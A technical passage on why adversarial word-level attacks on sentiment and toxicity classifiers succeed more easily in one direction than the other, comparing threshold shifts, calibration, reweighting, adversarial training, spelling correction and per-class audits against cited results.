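The next table shows hypothetical results from the earlier model, in which positive and negative texts have normally distributed scores with means of +1 and −1. In the first column of results, class imbalance is the only cause, and edits can move any text's score by 0.5. In the second, the attacker has stronger words of praise than of criticism, so edits can raise a negative text's score by 0.8 but lower a positive text's score by only 0.4. Success rates on positive texts come before the slash.

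| Hypothetical test | Class imbalance only | Stronger words of praise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 80% positive | 8% / 32% | 6% / 50% |
| Trained on 50% positive | 18% / 18% | 14% / 31% |
| Trained on 20% positive | 32% / 8% | 25% / 15% |
| Trained on 80% positive, texts matched by margin | 25% / 25% | 20% / 40% |

The easier direction reverses between 80% and 20% in both columns, so a reversal would not show that imbalance was the only cause. The two explanations predict different results for the balanced classifier and for the matched texts, whose margins in this example are spread evenly from 0 to 2.

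### Moving the threshold

Let $m(x)=\ln\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}$ be a text's score in log-odds and $\tau$ the threshold on that scale. The margin is $m(x)-\tau$ for a positive text and $\tau-m(x)$ for a negative one. Raising $\tau$ by 0.5 lowers the margin of every correctly labelled positive text by 0.5 and raises that of every correctly labelled negative text by the same amount, which makes positive texts easier to flip and negative ones harder.

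*Calibrate Before Use* gives an example of the size of such a shift. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.68, an increase of 0.75 in log-odds, would have given 94% accuracy.

Suppose an attacker can move the score by 0.5 in log-odds. A positive review that the model scores at 0.75 has a margin of 1.10 at the old threshold and 0.34 at the new one. A negative review scored at 0.45 has margins of 0.20 and 0.95, respectively. The attacker could flip only the negative review at the old threshold and only the positive review at the new one.

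If class imbalance caused the gap, moving the threshold can remove it. For the classifier trained on 80% positive texts, moving the threshold back to 0 changes the attack success rates in the two directions from 8% and 32% to 18% each, but it lowers accuracy on data with the same 80/20 mix from 89% to 84%.

A threshold can also hide a gap that has another cause. With the stronger words of praise and balanced training, a threshold of about 0.42 brings both attack success rates to roughly 20%, but it lowers clean accuracy on positive texts from 84% to 72%. The success rates would also be unequal again for an attacker with a different word list.

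### Calibration on content-free inputs

Calibration chooses the threshold without any labelled test data. With the two-example prompt described earlier, GPT-3 scored "N/A" as 61.8% positive. Dividing each label's probability by its value for "N/A" makes the answer "positive" when

$$\frac{s}{0.618}>\frac{1-s}{0.382},\quad\text{that is, when } s>0.618.$$

The correction is therefore equivalent to using a threshold of 0.618. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) states the underlying assumption that a content-free input should ideally receive equal probabilities for all labels. This is a reasonable target if both labels are equally common. But if four in five incoming reviews are complaints, a model that predicts "negative" for an empty text is not making a mistake.

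Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, show that many calibration methods only shift the decision boundary. They instead replace the log-odds $m$ with $wm+b$ and learn $w$ and $b$ from the examples in the prompt. A negative $w$ swaps the two labels, which helps when the model is systematically wrong. In their example, shifting the boundary raises a model's accuracy from 30% to at most 50%, while also allowing the labels to be swapped raises it to 80%.

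With two labels and a positive $w$, however, the new rule is $m\ge -b/w$, which is still a threshold on $m$. Rescaling the score does not change how far an edit moves a text relative to the boundary, so it can't correct unequal sensitivity. With more labels, a separate $w$ for each can change which label scores highest. On a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with five labels, the method raised one model's accuracy from 25% to 44%. Gundem and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered text, so the effect on attacks is unknown.

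The content-free input should also resemble attacked text, so for a misspelling attack a tester could use real reviews with the opinion words misspelled. Random words from the task's own texts, the option described earlier, do not work for every task. *Batch Calibration* found that they failed on question-answer pairs, as "N/A" did.

For prompted models, reordering the examples in the prompt is an easy version of the controlled experiment. *Calibrate Before Use* gave a small version of GPT-3 three positive examples followed by one negative example, and nearly 90% of its answers were "negative". A researcher could reorder the same four examples and repeat the attack. If the easier direction of attack changed with the order, the model's default label would be a likely cause, because the model, the examples and the test reviews would not have changed.

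### Giving the smaller class more weight

Class reweighting makes errors on the smaller class count for more during training. In the model with 80% positive texts, counting each negative text four times puts the threshold back at 0, just as moving it by hand would. In a neural network, reweighting can also change the representation, so it may do more than moving the threshold does.

The best evidence from text comes from Qaraei and Babbar, who used reweighting to lower attack success on rare tags by 10 to 40 points. On a set of Wikipedia articles, however, the most common tags became easier to attack. The researchers attribute this mostly to "wiki" and "wikipedia", two tags that occur in more than 80% of the articles and received tiny weights.

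Part of their weighting gives a tag with $n$ training examples the weight

$$C=\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.9^{\,n}}.$$

This factor is 1 for a single example, 0.15 for ten and 0.10 for any number above about fifty. A sentiment dataset has thousands of examples of each label, so the factor would treat both labels alike. Weights inversely proportional to class size would be the natural choice there, but they would change nothing on a balanced dataset.

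Qaraei and Babbar also found a second asymmetry, between removing a correct tag and adding a wrong one. Removal succeeded 84% to 97% of the time, while addition succeeded only 2% to 54% of the time. Their explanation is that an attacker can easily find and replace the words that support a tag, but has to search a huge vocabulary for words that would add one. Class weights do not address that difference in difficulty.

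### Adversarial training

Arockiaraj and colleagues report that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.12 to 0.48. They searched for triggers, added them to the training reviews, retrained the classifier and repeated the cycle 100 times. The best version was trained only on reviews with triggers, while versions that also kept the original reviews reached 0.33.

They tested only attacks from negative to positive. The detailed results also start from 0.03, while the abstract starts from 0.12. The 0.12 figure matches another model's accuracy under their best trigger in the same direction.

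Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 0.825 to 0.839, but it too was probably measured only on negative reviews. All four accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct predictions on the 428 negative reviews in the SST-2 development set: 353 and 359 without triggers, 13 and 209 with them. On such data, a classifier that had only become more likely to predict "negative" would also look more robust.

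A simple threshold shift cannot explain these numbers. If scores on negative reviews follow a normal distribution, a shift large enough to raise accuracy under attack from 3% to 49% would also have raised clean accuracy to over 99%. The classifier must have learned to give less weight to such triggers. It may have done so by discounting praise at the start of a review, which could make positive reviews that open with praise easier to flip. Testing the retrained model on positive reviews would show whether this happened.

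Ordinary adversarial training does not make classes equally robust. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found gaps between classes of up to 40 to 50 points on several standard image datasets and up to 80 points on the much larger ImageNet. Two modified forms of adversarial training are designed to reduce these gaps, but the evidence for both also comes from images.

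The first gives each class its own perturbation budget. RobustLT, from Zhang and colleagues, sets the budget for class $y$ to

$$\varepsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon+\alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\ln K_{y'}}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average budget, $P(y')$ is the share of examples in class $y'$, and $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by that of class $y$. The setting $\alpha$ controls how unequal the budgets are. With 80% positive examples and $\alpha=0.2$, positive examples get a budget of $0.8\varepsilon$ and negative ones $1.8\varepsilon$.

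This formula uses only class sizes. On a balanced dataset such as IMDb, every $K_y$ is 1 and the fraction becomes 0/0, so the developer would have to choose the budgets from measured success rates. A larger budget for one class also shifts errors to the other.

The second form uses a worst-class objective, which trains the model to minimize errors on whichever class has the most under attack. This makes accuracy under attack more equal but can leave the attack's success rates unequal. In the earlier example with equal class sizes and unequal spread, the best boundary for this objective is −0.5. Accuracy under attack is then 84% for both classes, but the attack flips 5.9% of correctly classified positive texts and 9.8% of correctly classified negative ones. A boundary near −0.25 would make both success rates about 7%.

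### Limiting what an edit can do

A defense can make attacks in both directions harder only if it reduces how far edits move the score. The spelling corrector of Pruthi and colleagues does this by restoring the original word or replacing the misspelled one with "a". One-letter misspellings cut BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adversarial training raised it only to 47.0%, because it did not protect against misspellings of words that had not been attacked during training. The corrector with "a" as its fallback raised accuracy under attack to 75.0% but lowered accuracy on clean text by two points.

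Replacing unrecognised words with "a" worked better for BERT than passing them on unchanged, which gave 68.0%. BERT treats every misspelling as a different input, so an attacker can try many and keep the one that works. The replacement turns them all into the same input. Pruthi and colleagues do not give results by class. The corrector also does not protect against triggers made of correctly spelled words.

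### Auditing each class

GF-Score, the method of Shah and colleagues, measures robustness by class without running an attack. For an image with correct label $y$, it computes

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\max\Big\{p_y-\max_{j\ne y}p_j,\;0\Big\},$$

where $p_j$ is the model's score for label $j$. The theory behind the method makes $g$ a lower bound on the size of the change needed to alter the label. Averaging $g$ within each class gives the class scores. Four measures summarise them: the gap between the highest and lowest, a Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality), the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the gap.

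With two labels, these measures overlap. At $\lambda=0.5$, the value Shah and colleagues use, the penalised mean equals the lowest score. For example, class scores of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. None of the measures shows which class is weaker, so an audit for directional asymmetry has to report both class scores.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on 22 image models. Two of them had a class with a score of 0.000, although their overall scores were 0.28 and 0.36. After adjusting one setting, the method ranked 17 CIFAR-10 models in much the same order as a leaderboard based on attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.87. That check compared whole models, so it doesn't show that the method ranks classes correctly. The bound also concerns small changes to pixels, which are different from word replacements. A sentiment audit would still need real attacks on both classes.

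In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, a study of toxicity classifiers, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) show how much an overall result can conceal. They looked for attention heads (small components that pass information between words) whose removal made attacks fail. They then varied the share of toxic comments in the test set from 10% to 90%, but did not vary the training data, so they did not test class imbalance as a cause.

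For RoBERTa on a set of online comments, switching off two heads had these effects, in percentage points:

| Toxic share of test set | Gain in accuracy under attack | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 36.9 |

Each figure is an average over the two classes, weighted by their shares, so the results for each class can be calculated from the first and last rows. Accuracy under attack rose by about 97 points on non-toxic comments and by almost nothing on toxic ones. Clean accuracy fell by about 41 points on toxic comments and rose by about 3 on non-toxic ones. The defence therefore helped the classifier correctly classify non-toxic comments that the attack had made look toxic, but not toxic comments that it had disguised.

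In the natural data, only 7.9% of the comments were toxic, and the same defence appeared to lower clean accuracy by just 0.6 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the heads detect toxic text, so removing them pushes the classifier towards "non-toxic", much as changing the threshold would. On a second dataset, of machine-generated statements, the same calculation for RoBERTa gives gains of about 26 points on non-toxic texts and 40 on toxic ones, with little loss of clean accuracy in either class.
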